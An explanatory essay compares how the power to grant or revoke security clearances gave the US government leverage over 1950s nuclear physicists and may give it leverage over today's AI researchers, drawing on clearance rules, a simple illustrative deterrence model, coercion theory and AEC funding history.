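# Security clearances as leverage over scientists: Cold War physicists and AI researchers compared

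## What a security clearance is and why it may give the government leverage

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information, which the government keeps secret to protect national security. Secret work requires a clearance, but having one doesn't entitle anyone to a job. The agency that grants a clearance can also withdraw it, and many American nuclear physicists of the 1950s had good reason to fear that. It is less clear that today's AI researchers have much to fear, because most have well-paid private jobs that involve no government secrets.

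Two invented cases illustrate the contrast. In the first, a physicist at a weapons laboratory in 1953 gets a letter saying that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) has withdrawn his clearance. The AEC was the US agency that ran nuclear weapons, reactors and much of nuclear research from 1947 to 1975. The next morning a guard turns him away from the laboratory. His notebooks are inside, and he may no longer read them. He can look for a university post, but the accelerator he would want to use there may well be funded by the AEC, and potential employers will wonder what the AEC knows about him.

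Suppose a machine-learning researcher in 2026 works at a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The lab does a little classified work for the Pentagon, and she spends a few days a month on it in a locked room, without her phone. If the government withdraws her clearance, she has to leave that project, but she can go back to training models at the same salary. If losing the clearance hurts her relationship with her manager, she can look for another job through recruiters.

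The argument is about the typical case, since many physicists in 1953 did no secret work and some AI researchers in 2026 do mostly secret work. It also depends on exactly what the government takes away.

### How a person gets a clearance

Nobody can apply for a clearance on their own. Under the process described in the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a federal agency has to sponsor the person for a particular post. If a private company decides that an employee needs classified information for a government contract, it tells the agency it is working for, which chooses whether to start the process. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about their life, and investigators check the answers against records and, where the clearance level requires it, interviews. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries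 out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts the agency's share of national security clearance decisions at 85 percent.

A federal official, never a contractor, decides whether to grant a clearance, using thirteen published guidelines that range from allegiance and foreign influence to debt, drinking and the handling of secrets. Very little disqualifies a candidate automatically. According to Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, officials weigh the whole of a person's history, including how long ago a problem occurred and what the person has done about it since. This leaves a lot to the official's judgment. Under *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which still sets the basic standard, nobody has a right to a clearance, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." An official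 can therefore refuse a clearance without proving that the person is dangerous.

Clearances come in three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak would do. To see classified information, a person with the right clearance must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires that particular information. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, according to the last full count the Congressional Research Service could find. Roughly a third were contractors or others outside the government's workforce.

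Only US citizens normally qualify for a security clearance. An agency that badly needs a foreigner's expertise can issue a Limited Access Authorization, but only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of the person's life. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the authorization goes no higher than the Secret level and covers one program or project, and DCSA cancels it when that work ends. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), the legal research institute LawAI studied how the government might bring in outside experts during an AI emergency. It listed the citizenship rule among the main barriers because a significant portion of the AI experts in America are not citizens. The government can't pressure those researchers by threatening to withdraw a clearance, since they never had one.

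People who do qualify typically wait months for a clearance. In 2026, DCSA told an industry committee that an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took an average of 243 days and a Secret one took 197, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers. Over half of that time, 126 days for Top Secret and 117 for Secret, passed after the investigators had finished, while the file waited for a decision.

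The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives shorter times of 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret. These figures leave out the decision stage and the slowest tenth of cases, so they do not really contradict the longer ones. The council also estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start on a preliminary decision before their vetting is finished, though its data are patchy and cover many posts that involve no secrets. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that average waits for Top Secret clearances lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

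These delays make people who already have a clearance more valuable to a contractor staffing a secret project, since clearing someone new takes most of a year. An employer with no secret projects has no reason to care. The delays therefore increase the government's leverage over people who want to stay in cleared work, but have almost no effect on people who are happy outside it.

### How a person loses one

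Most clearances end routinely. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency must end a person's access once the job no longer requires it. Walsh and colleagues write that when someone moves to an uncleared job, the clearance usually goes inactive, but the person's eligibility stays valid for a set period. A government employee who leaves and returns within two years can normally regain access without a full new investigation if the last one is less than five years old and a records check reveals no problems.

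An agency revokes a clearance when it decides that the holder no longer meets the standards. The 1995 order gives the holder some protection. They are entitled to a written explanation, as far as secrecy allows, and to the documents behind the decision on request. They can reply, with a lawyer at their own expense, and appear in person at some stage. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the panel is part of the agency, and the agency's head appoints its members and can take over the final decision. The head can also withhold any of these procedures by certifying that providing it would damage national security.

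A bigger gap is that these protections apply only when an agency finds a person unfit. If the agency instead finds that the person no longer *needs* access, the order makes that finding conclusive, and the review procedure does not apply. An official who wanted to remove an awkward adviser could presumably do it this way without alleging anything. It would keep the adviser away from secrets as effectively as a revocation, with much less damage to their reputation.

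The government can also revoke a clearance at any time. Investigators used to re-examine holders of Top Secret clearances about every five years. The government now runs automated record checks continuously, and ClearanceJobs put the number of contractor staff under such checks at roughly 984,000. An unresolved alert can stop a person from moving to a new contract even if no official revokes their clearance.

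### The Atomic Energy Commission and the Q clearance

Physicists in 1953 faced an older version of this system, in which one agency held most of the power. The AEC took over the wartime bomb project, including its laboratories and factories, at the start of 1947. Its Q clearance gave access to secret nuclear information, above all what the law called Restricted Data, which is secret from its creation even when a private person produces it. Wulf, a security officer in the agency's San Francisco office, wrote in *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (1976) that every AEC employee held a "sensitive" post and therefore needed a full FBI background investigation. Most agencies today require a clearance only for particular posts, but the AEC required one for all its employees, so someone who lost a clearance could hardly move to an uncleared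 job within the agency.

In April 1953 President Eisenhower tightened scrutiny of federal employees by ordering that every civilian appointment in the federal government be subject to investigation. That order stayed in force until 2017. In January 1975 the government split the AEC in two, and the clearance program went to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The Department of Energy, which later absorbed that agency, still grants Q clearances. Its procedures are in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, under the name "access authorization".

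The AEC was unusual mainly because of what it controlled besides the Q clearance. The agency that ruled on a physicist's loyalty also owned the weapons laboratories and paid for much of the nuclear research done elsewhere. DCSA decides on clearances, but it does not own the AI data centers or pay the AI researchers.

### The argument that the threat has weakened

US courts seldom review the merits of a clearance decision. The Supreme Court treated that judgment as the executive branch's own in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), and a federal appeals court relied on the ruling again in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). One exception is still in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called the revocation of the lawyer Mark Zaid's clearance "retribution", and the government appealed.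 In general, though, officials who can revoke a clearance rarely have to justify the decision to a judge, which may give them leverage over the person who holds it.

Clearance leverage, then, is the influence over a person's conduct that the government gains by being able to refuse or withdraw a clearance. A scientist who stays off a petition because an official might pull their clearance is under that influence, even if no official ever mentions it. The case for thinking that this leverage is weaker today runs as follows:

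1. A threat to withdraw something is as strong as the person's need for it.
2. Nuclear physicists in the 1950s needed cleared work, or needed the agencies behind it.
3. Most AI researchers need neither.
4. So the threat to withdraw a clearance is weaker against AI researchers than it was against those physicists.

The first premise is close to common sense, but "need" has to be defined. The natural measure is the person's outside option, the best position they could take without a clearance. If that position is nearly as good as their current one, they lose little when the clearance is withdrawn, apart from any damage to their reputation. The premise is also a simplification, because a threat that nobody expects the government to carry out is weak however much the person could lose.

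The part of the second premise after "or" matters because a physicist who had never opened a secret file might still have depended on an AEC grant or on time at an AEC machine. If only secret work counted, the premise would cover far fewer people and the contrast with AI would shrink. The argument holds only if a large share of physicists were very dependent, and whether they were is a historical question.

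There is some direct evidence for the third premise. LawAI interviewed people across government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and concluded that the vast majority of American AI security talent works outside the government. By this it means people with the technical skill to deal with AI risks to national security, who are probably closer to secret work than the average AI researcher. But people outside the government can still hold clearances. LawAI's count includes research organisations such as MITRE and RAND, which do a good deal of classified work, and a researcher there may be as exposed to government leverage as any physicist was. The finding therefore supports the premise for most researchers but doesn't show how many are exceptions.

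The same study suggests that much of the need is now on the government's side, because it might be unable to bring in these experts fast enough in a crisis. Even expedited hiring usually takes three to six months, and federal pay ceilings would probably rule out keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at private-sector salaries. An agency in that position loses help it needs each time it turns a willing expert away.

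The conclusion is only that the threat is weaker than it was in 1953, and a weaker threat could still silence a researcher who cares about defence work or has built a career on it. The argument also relies on the unstated assumption that control over clearances affects only cleared work. Both of the main objections challenge that assumption. The first is that officials may be able to press researchers through their employers. Under the contractor rules in the eCFR, nobody at a company gets classified access until the company itself has been approved, so a lab that wants government business has its own reasons to restrain its staff. The second is that the government could make clearances a condition of private research. The National Security Agency, the US code-making and code-breaking agency, has been weighing this for sensitive cryptography work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights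 restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

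## Excluding, punishing and compelling: how strong is the threat?

An official who controls a scientist's clearance can use it for three purposes, and it works much better for some than for others. *Exclusion* means keeping a person out of cleared work. *Punishment* means using the loss of a clearance to penalize a person for what they said or did. *Compulsion* means making a person do work they would otherwise refuse.

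Excluding, punishing and compelling differ in how much they depend on the scientist. A physicist barred from a laboratory in 1953 was excluded whether or not he minded. Punishment works only if he minds. Compulsion depends on him most, because he has to turn up and do the work well enough for it to be useful. An agency can do two of these at once. If the AEC removes a physicist from a bomb project because he criticised it in public, it has excluded him and probably punished him, but it has also lost his work on the bomb.

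Punishing one scientist may also lead colleagues who see it to keep quiet. Most of the argument about clearance leverage concerns this deterrent effect, which falls short of compulsion. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) quotes a 1930 international convention that defines compulsory labour as work "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" for which the person did not volunteer. Staying off a petition out of fear does not meet this definition, because it is not work.

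### What a person stands to lose

The sociologist Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A person's dependence rises with how much they want what the other party controls, and falls with how easily they can get it elsewhere.

A small model applies this to clearances. It is only an illustration: it comes from no published source, and the numbers are invented. Let C be the value of a person's present position, U the value of their outside option, and S the spillover harm, meaning what they lose in uncleared work because the government withdrew the clearance. The loss from withdrawal is then

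L = (C − U) + S

Each value includes everything the person cares about, such as pay, interesting problems and influence. U is what they could have after leaving cleared work quietly, and S is the extra damage from leaving under suspicion, so the two do not overlap.

Suppose a scientist is deciding whether to criticise a weapons program publicly. Let q be the chance that they would lose their clearance for doing so. The threat deters them when q × L is greater than the value they put on speaking out. The table uses q = 0.5.

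| | C | U | S | L | q × L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist in the 1950s | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| AI researcher whose private job gains a little from a cleared project | 310 | 300 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| The same researcher if all frontier work required a clearance | 310 | 150 | 5 | 165 | 82.5 |

If speaking out is worth 20 to each of them, the physicist keeps quiet and the AI researcher speaks. She would speak even if she were certain to lose her clearance, because her loss would be only 15. The physicist would also speak if he thought the risk of losing his clearance was below one in three. But if all frontier work required a clearance, the AI researcher would keep quiet.

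She is protected because she could do nearly as well without the clearance. Her high salary doesn't protect her, since C is 310 in both of her rows. The government can weaken her protection without going as far as the last row. To give her as much to lose as the physicist, it could lower U from 300 to 255, or raise S from 5 to 50 by making other employers wary of her.

It is less clear whether the rule in the last row would give the government more leverage than it had in the 1950s. The researcher's loss of 165 is nearly three times the physicist's, but it is 53 percent of what she has, compared with 60 percent for him. If people with more to lose also value speaking their minds more, the percentages are the better comparison, and the rule would roughly restore the old leverage.

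The condition for deterrence has the same form as one in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984), a well-known model of why employers pay more than they seem to need to. In that model, a worker makes an effort only if the chance of being caught and fired for shirking, multiplied by the loss from becoming unemployed, is at least as large as what the worker gains by shirking. If a fired worker could immediately get an equally good job, the threat of firing would not deter shirking. The AI researcher in the middle row is close to that position.

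Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so a new employer learns nothing from a worker's having been fired, and S, as used above, is zero. That is a poor assumption for clearances, because an employer may well suspect that the government knows something bad about a researcher who has lost one. Firms in their model also create the penalty themselves, by paying enough to make the job worth keeping. A government could do the same by giving cleared researchers data or computing power that they can't get elsewhere, but it would have to make them better off before it gained this leverage.

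The strength of each threat depends on what the scientist believes. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025), a review of research on employers' power over wages, notes that workers can misjudge what they would earn elsewhere. A physicist who wrongly believes that no university would hire him is as easy to silence as one who is right.

### Why it is hard to make anyone work

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer offers a worker a contract, and a worker who refuses gets their outside option minus whatever harm the employer can inflict first. Coercion means making refusal worse. Employers in the model use less coercion on workers with good outside options because those workers put in less effort, and coercion is most useful when the employer wants a lot of effort.

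Withdrawing a clearance adds little to the harm of refusing secret work. Someone who has never held a clearance can turn down such work and carry on as before. If they hope to do cleared work one day, the prospect of being denied a clearance may influence them, but it can't push them into work they don't want. Someone who quits a cleared job has already given up C − U by choice, so S is the only remaining threat. Officials would have to take deliberate steps to inflict it, because access normally lapses without any accusation when a person leaves. Conscription and the Defense Production Act are separate powers with their own legal limits, and the priority rules in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* expressly exclude employment contracts.

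The threat can compel someone who wants to refuse one assignment but keep the rest of a cleared job. Suppose the AEC tells the physicist to work on a weapon he objects to, and will withdraw his clearance if he refuses. Refusing would leave him with 40, which is his outside option of 60 minus 20 for the damage to his name. If distaste and a bad conscience lower the job's value to him from 100 to 70, he is still better off doing the work, so he does it. Without the threat, he would have refused and kept the full 100.

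If his objection is worth 50, doing the work leaves him with only 50, so he does better to resign quietly and take the 60. He stays only if he expects officials to damage his reputation even after he resigns. The AI researcher would leave her cleared project once her objection was worth more than 10. In both cases officials can push until the person would rather quit, and only S lets them push further. Even then they may gain little, because a reluctant researcher can be slow and unimaginative in ways that are hard to prove.

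A professor who advises the Pentagon on AI for a token fee would hardly miss the income. But she values being heard by the people who make the decisions, and no private employer can offer her that. If being heard is worth 80 to her, she has more to lose than the physicist. Presumably few AI researchers are in this position, but they include the ones whose dissent officials would hear first. The threat is still partly self-defeating, because an adviser who holds back every unwelcome opinion has less influence to protect.

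Some people would be glad to lose their clearance. A researcher might dislike the classified project her manager has put her on, but not ask to leave because that might look disloyal. Say her job is worth 290 to her with the project and 300 without it. If the government withdraws her clearance, she gains 10 and loses 5 in reputation, so L is −5. The threat therefore gives her a slight reason to speak out. The government can still exclude her by withdrawing her clearance, but it can't punish her that way.

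### Is withholding a privilege a threat?

Officials might reply that they are not threatening anyone, because nobody has a right to a clearance and withdrawing one only ends a favour. Philosophers have argued about this kind of reply since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* discusses. On Nozick's account, A coerces B only if A credibly tells B that an action will bring a bad consequence and B refrains from it partly for that reason.

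Clearance leverage is broader than this. A physicist who stays off a petition because of what happened to a colleague may have received no message from anyone. And a physicist who signs it and loses his clearance has been punished but not coerced, because the threat didn't stop him.

Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline and an offer would not. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual beatings, but a threat if the baseline is how people should be treated. Nozick resolved this by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here makes the proposal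 a threat.

Clearance holders can usually expect to keep their clearances, even though the government does not owe them one. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) borrows a similar case from Daniel Lyons, in which a donor who has given a college money for years says he will stop unless it admits more women. He owes the college nothing and his demand may be just, but Zimmerman still counts this as a coercive threat because the college had come to expect the money. By the same reasoning, an official who tells a clearance holder to keep quiet or lose the clearance is making a threat, while one who proposes a clearance in exchange for silence to someone who has never had one is making an offer.

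Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gives the officials a better defence. Wertheimer first asks whether a proposal would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, which often depends on whether it violates their rights. He then asks whether the person had any reasonable choice but to give in. The officials seem to pass the first test if nobody has a right to a clearance, though a person with no right to a benefit can still have a right not to lose it for a bad reason, such as lawful criticism of the government. The second test depends largely on what other work is open to the person. The AI researcher plainly has a reasonable alternative, but it is debatable whether the physicist does.

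Zimmerman objects to defining coercion in terms of rights. People think coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, he argues, so we should be able to identify coercion before deciding who is in the right. For him, a threat coerces only if complying is better for the person than defying it by more than some threshold. In the model above, if the loss of the clearance is certain, that margin is L minus the value of speaking out, which is 40 for the physicist and −5 for the AI researcher. Zimmerman doubts that anyone can fix the threshold precisely, but it has to be above zero, so the researcher is not coerced.

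Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, criticises the whole tradition that followed Nozick for treating coercion as pressure on a person's will. In his alternative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, coercion rests on the power to enforce decisions through force, violence and the threat of them. The guard at the laboratory gate fits that description much better than a lost salary does. The encyclopedia also observes that direct force is good at preventing people from doing things but usually bad at getting them to do something in particular, which is much the same contrast as the one between exclusion and compulsion.

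### Taking away the alternatives

In Zimmerman's harder cases, someone removes a person's alternatives and then makes an offer. A dictator abolishes his subjects' civil liberties, then restores them bit by bit to people who perform disagreeable tasks. Each proposal improves on the subject's current situation, so it is an offer, but Zimmerman calls it coercive because the dictator took away the better situation. He also compares two factory owners on an island who offer the same miserable job to a starving castaway. In his view, the owner who kidnapped the man and left him on the beach coerces him, while the owner who happened to find him there exploits him.

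The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the dispute over such offers may be mostly verbal, since the coercion lies in whatever keeps the person from the better alternative. That seems right. On this view, a government that required a clearance for all frontier AI research would coerce the researcher by removing the outside option of 300, even if it then described every clearance it granted as a favour.

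Employers have an interest in such changes. Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, model plantation owners who lobby the government to evict and jail squatting smallholders, to make life off the plantation worth less. They apply the model to 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 to 1913. Milder rules can have a similar effect. Kline notes that limits on changing jobs, such as those on some foreign workers in the United States, may let employers pay them less relative to what they produce.

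Economists call this kind of power *monopsony*, a term that originally suggested a single dominant employer, as in a company town. In Kline's basic model, each worker accepts a job only if the wage beats their outside option. The employer can't see those options, so it offers everyone the same wage. A lower wage means more profit per worker but fewer workers, so how far the employer can underpay them depends on how many would leave. Kline cites an average estimate, from studies in leading journals, that a 1 percent rise in a firm's wage brings in about 4.5 percent more workers. At that rate, a firm would pay workers about 82 percent of what they add to its revenue.

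So an employer can have some of this power even when it has competitors. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, points to the difficulty of job searches and the differences between jobs, as well as the number of employers. An AI researcher attached to a particular team may therefore have a worse outside option than recruiters' offers suggest.

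An employer has to choose, to some extent, between using its position to lower wages and using it to control conduct. If it pays less, it lowers C and leaves its workers with less to lose. A single employer gains leverage over what its workers say only to the extent that it pays them more than they could get in another line of work.

Competition between frontier labs protects a researcher because a lab that wants her can hire her whatever the government thinks of her. That protection disappears if every lab needs the same official's permission to employ her. The official would then have the same power over her as a sole employer, without employing her. For some physicists in the 1950s, the AEC both decided on their clearances and employed them.

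## How far 1950s physicists depended on the government

The second premise is that nuclear physicists in the 1950s needed cleared work or the agencies that sponsored it. The evidence for this is mostly about funding. David Kaiser's lecture *Cold War Classroom* (2020) cites figures published in 1987 by a fellow historian, Paul Forman. By Forman's count, defence agencies supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic basic research in physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954. He counted the AEC as a defence agency, although it was nominally civilian.

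Kaiser says that American funding for basic physics also rose 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency to pay for basic research, but the defence share of funding still rose.

### Most of this money paid for unclassified research

Forman's percentages measure how far physicists depended on the agencies' money. Far fewer depended on clearances, because much of the research involved no secrets. In *Government Support of Basic Research in University Physics Departments 1952-53*, J. Howard McMillen, who ran the NSF's physics program, estimated that the government spent $17.1 million, give or take 5 or 10 percent, on unclassified basic research in those departments in the year to June 1953. The AEC provided 55 percent, the Navy 27, the Air Force 7 and the Army 4. At least 93 percent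 of this money, which paid for work that needed no clearance, therefore came from agencies on Forman's list.

The AEC's director of research, Thomas Johnson, described the arrangement in an April 1953 address to the American Physical Society, *The AEC's Physics Research*. He said most of his division's research was unclassified, especially in physics. University scientists usually proposed the projects themselves. The AEC's staff asked three or four respected physicists for an opinion on each proposal, then decided whether to fund it.

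A professor studying mesons, a kind of subatomic particle, could have lost his Q clearance and continued his research, as long as the AEC kept paying for it. But the AEC could also stop paying without revoking his clearance, so grants were a separate means of pressure.

A professor who lost a grant would not normally have lost his job. Johnson said that AEC contracts usually paid university staff for only part of their time, and the university paid some of the salaries and overheads. Forman's percentages presumably leave out most of what professors earned for teaching.

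The loss would have been worst for physicists who used large machines. More than half of McMillen's total, about $9 million, went to big accelerator programs. The AEC paid nearly the whole bill when a university ran a large cyclotron, and a physicist who fell out with the AEC could hardly have built one from his university's budget. The AEC had also helped to fund the work reported in 94 of the 123 papers on cosmic rays, mesons, neutrons and nuclear reactions at the meeting where Johnson spoke.

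### Where physicists worked

Research grants mattered less to the profession as a whole. Seltzer and Cain's *Employment Outlook for Physicists*, a 1953 careers guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated that the United States had between 15,000 and 20,000 physicists. About a third worked in education, mainly at colleges and universities. In a 1951 survey, 78 percent of the physicists at educational institutions gave teaching as their main function and only 19 percent gave research. Many of the teachers also did some research, but government contracts were not their main source of income.

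About 3,000 physicists held federal posts in mid-1951, more than three quarters of them in the Defense Department. The AEC itself employed few. Universities or large companies ran its seven major research centres under contract, and Seltzer and Cain say these centres used a large number of physicists. A physicist there might be on a university's payroll while the AEC paid for his laboratory and decided whether he could enter it.

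Most physicists did not work on nuclear physics. In the 1951 survey, 15 percent named it as their strongest field, behind electronics at 18 percent and just ahead of optics at 14. These proportions are rough, because the survey reached somewhat less than half of the profession and overrepresented people with doctorates. Nuclear physics was more popular among graduate students, 23 percent of whom named it. Since 36 percent had not yet specialised, that was more than a third of the students who had chosen a field.

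Many of these students were heading for AEC work. Johnson estimated that about 220 people a year earned doctorates in the branches of physics related to atomic energy. About 10 percent of them stayed in universities with funding from his division, 20 percent joined a national laboratory, 45 percent worked for the AEC or its contractors on other programs, and 25 percent left for other jobs. The 45 percent presumably included most of the people going into weapons and reactors, where a clearance was essential. That group and the national laboratory recruits totaled about 143 people a year, when American universities were awarding nearly 500 physics doctorates a year across all branches.

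The number of physicists who held clearances would be a better measure, but the nearest figure covers all American scientists and engineers. By 1950, according to the Nuclear Museum, roughly 10 percent of them had been made to give loyalty pledges to keep a clearance. The share among physicists was almost certainly higher, because so many worked for the Defense Department or the AEC's contractors, but it could still have been well under half.

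### Did the shortage of physicists protect them?

Physicists who wanted to leave government work had somewhere to go, and it usually paid better. Seltzer and Cain give these median incomes from the 1951 survey, including consulting fees and other professional earnings:

| Employer | All ages | Ages 50–54 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational institutions | $5,600 | $6,700 |
| Government | $6,300 | $8,100 |
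| Private industry | $7,000 | $11,700 |

Industry paid more at every level of education, so the gap doesn't simply reflect differences in education. Employers were also short of physicists in mid-1953, especially those with advanced degrees or long experience. Nuclear physics was among the specialties with the worst shortages.

This is a serious problem for the premise. A physicist whom several companies want to hire has a good outside option, at least in money. In the earlier model, the physicist stood to lose 60. If the shortage raised his outside option from 60 to 80, he would lose only 40. With an even chance of losing his clearance, he would then be indifferent between speaking and keeping quiet.

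But the defence program was the main cause of the shortage. Seltzer and Cain expected atomic energy and other defence work to offer more openings than other areas, and many of those jobs must have required a clearance, which excluded physicists without one however short of staff the employer was.

Industry also depended partly on the government. Private companies did about $2.5 billion of research and development in 1952, in all fields of science and engineering, but industry spent only $1.4 billion of its own money on research. The government paid for most of the rest. A physicist at a company with defence contracts, such as Edward Condon at Corning Glass, could still need a clearance for part of his job.

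Pay is also a poor measure of what a nuclear physicist would miss if he lost his clearance. Professors were already giving up income to stay in universities, so they presumably valued something else about the work. A camera company could offer a neutron physicist more money and a secure job in optics, but not access to a reactor. The shortage probably removed most of the threat for someone who cared mainly about income, but it did much less for someone who wanted to keep doing nuclear physics.

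The shortage of physicists also gave officials a reason to hesitate before dismissing one who would be hard to replace. In its July 1956 report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission said that a lack of technical staff limited the expansion of scientific programs more severely than any other factor. The Commission might still dismiss a competent physicist if Congress was scrutinizing it, because politicians were more likely to blame it for employing a suspected Communist than for finishing a reactor late.

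### The nuclear monopoly

Nuclear physicists had fewer alternatives than other physicists, partly because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors) under government control. The Senate committee that drafted the act called this a "Government monopoly", in a passage that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, 1951) quoted in its ninth report to Congress. Companies and universities could run the government's plants and laboratories under contract but could not compete with it. The AEC told Congress that contractors were gaining technical knowledge that they could get "in no other way" because of secrecy.

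The Act also created the category of Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the AEC released. Because such data were secret from the start, a reactor designer who lost his clearance could not simply continue on his own. His new calculations might be Restricted Data as soon as he wrote them down. An optics specialist who left a Navy laboratory could keep working on ordinary optics without this restriction.

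Congress loosened the government's monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors under licence. The government still owned the nuclear fuel until 1964. By mid-1956 the AEC had issued three construction permits for power reactors, two of them for large plants that Consolidated Edison and Commonwealth Edison planned to build without federal money. It had also issued 912 permits giving individuals and companies access to classified information useful to industry.

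A company could now employ a physicist without a clearance to work on reactors, but he still had to be cleared before he could use Restricted Data under one of these permits. Declassification helped him more than the permits did. In the first half of 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission reviewed more than 30,000 technical reports and found that nearly 11,000 no longer needed to be secret.

Some basic research remained secret. In *Physics, Physicists and Security* (1956), John Phelps and Ernest Pollard complained that the government had at times classified large areas of it, especially in nuclear physics. Their main example was controlled fusion, the attempt to generate power by joining light nuclei. The American physicist Richard Post had just published a long review of the subject but evidently had to leave out almost everything about current experiments. That spring, Igor Kurchatov, a leading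 Soviet physicist, had talked fairly specifically about his country's results during a visit to England. An American who wanted to work on fusion needed a clearance to find out what his colleagues had already tried.

### The fellowship dispute of 1949

Even students who would never see secret information could face a loyalty check. The AEC paid for fellowships in physics and other sciences, and left the selection to the National Research Council, a scientific body that chose fellows on merit. The FBI investigated only fellows who needed secret information. In May 1949 Congress learned that Hans Freistadt, a fellow who had not been investigated, was a Communist. He was a 23-year-old part-time instructor at the University of North Carolina, and according to TIME the AEC had given him $1,600 to study general relativity.

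Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accepted that a Communist could get an education, but not "at public expense". Nobody seriously argued that general relativity was a military secret. The AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, replied that bringing security procedures into nonsecret fields would set a dangerous precedent, but he soon gave way. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned against the checks, described his retreat in its *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949). All fellows would now have to swear a loyalty oath and sign a statement that they were not Communists. Freistadt lost both his fellowship and his teaching job.

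J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory and now chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee, objected to any investigation of these fellows, arguing in *A Letter to Senator McMahon* (1949) that they had not committed to doing secret work later. A panel of scientists had estimated that no more than 15 percent of scientists, even in the most relevant fields, would join the atomic energy programs. Johnson's figures for 1953 suggest that this estimate was far too low for nuclear physicists, though most of his students were already working on AEC projects. Some senators insisted that the AEC should train only people who would go on to its secret programs. The senators were wrong about the law, under which the AEC was to support research generally, but they came closer than Oppenheimer to predicting where nuclear physicists would end up.

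The oaths did not satisfy Congress. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney proposed a rider, an extra clause in a spending bill, that required an FBI investigation of every AEC fellow. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 2 August 1949. The Federation's *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported a week later that the AEC could not fund anyone if, after reading the FBI's report, it found reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal. This resembled a clearance decision, but it determined whether the student could have the money.

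The AEC responded by shrinking the program. For 1950–51 it offered no new fellowships to doctoral students, according to the Federation's *A National Science Foundation in 1950?* (1950). It offered new postdoctoral fellowships only where access to secret data was "required or desirable". Existing fellows in unclassified fields could apply for renewal only if they passed an FBI investigation and the AEC cleared them. The National Academy of Sciences, which helped to arrange this, called the requirement ill-advised for fellows who were neither doing secret work nor preparing for it.

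In March 1950, when Congress was considering checks like the rider's for the NSF, the Harvard physicist Norman Ramsey told The Harvard Crimson that very few of his students would fail, but that an FBI inquiry would discourage many from applying and turn professors into informers. Supporters of the rider could also argue that few students would fail, and that it required no more of them than the government required of its own employees. But if Ramsey was right, counting the students who failed would miss most of the effect.

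The rider affected only a small part of the AEC's unclassified research. It applied to fellowships, but most of the graduate students the AEC supported were paid assistants on research contracts. There were about 600 of these assistants in 1953, including those on contracts the AEC shared with the Navy. Still, the rider shows how the pressure could spread to students who avoided secret work. Once Congress had accepted that public money for science justified investigating the recipient's loyalty, these students could also have to satisfy the AEC.

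Scientists were still contesting that principle in 1956. A National Academy committee recommended that agencies award grants for unclassified research on scientific merit alone, unless evidence of disloyalty was serious enough to take to the legal authorities. In August the White House said that agencies would follow practices consistent with the recommendation. Phelps and Pollard found little evidence of how far agencies were doing so.

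### What physicists were afraid to say

Dependence gives the government leverage only if it changes what people do, and Phelps and Pollard offer some direct testimony that it did. They belonged to the Scientists' Committee on Security, a volunteer group that advised scientists with clearance problems and pressed for better rules. In December 1956, they recalled a time when many physicists hesitated to state firm views on security policy because doing so might put their own clearances at risk.

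Phelps and Pollard wanted the rules changed and did not say how many physicists they meant. They described silence on one subject, and the same physicists may have spoken freely about others. Still, Phelps and Pollard had unusually good contacts among scientists with clearance trouble, and in the same passage they praised the officials they dealt with, so they were hardly trying to make the government look as bad as possible.

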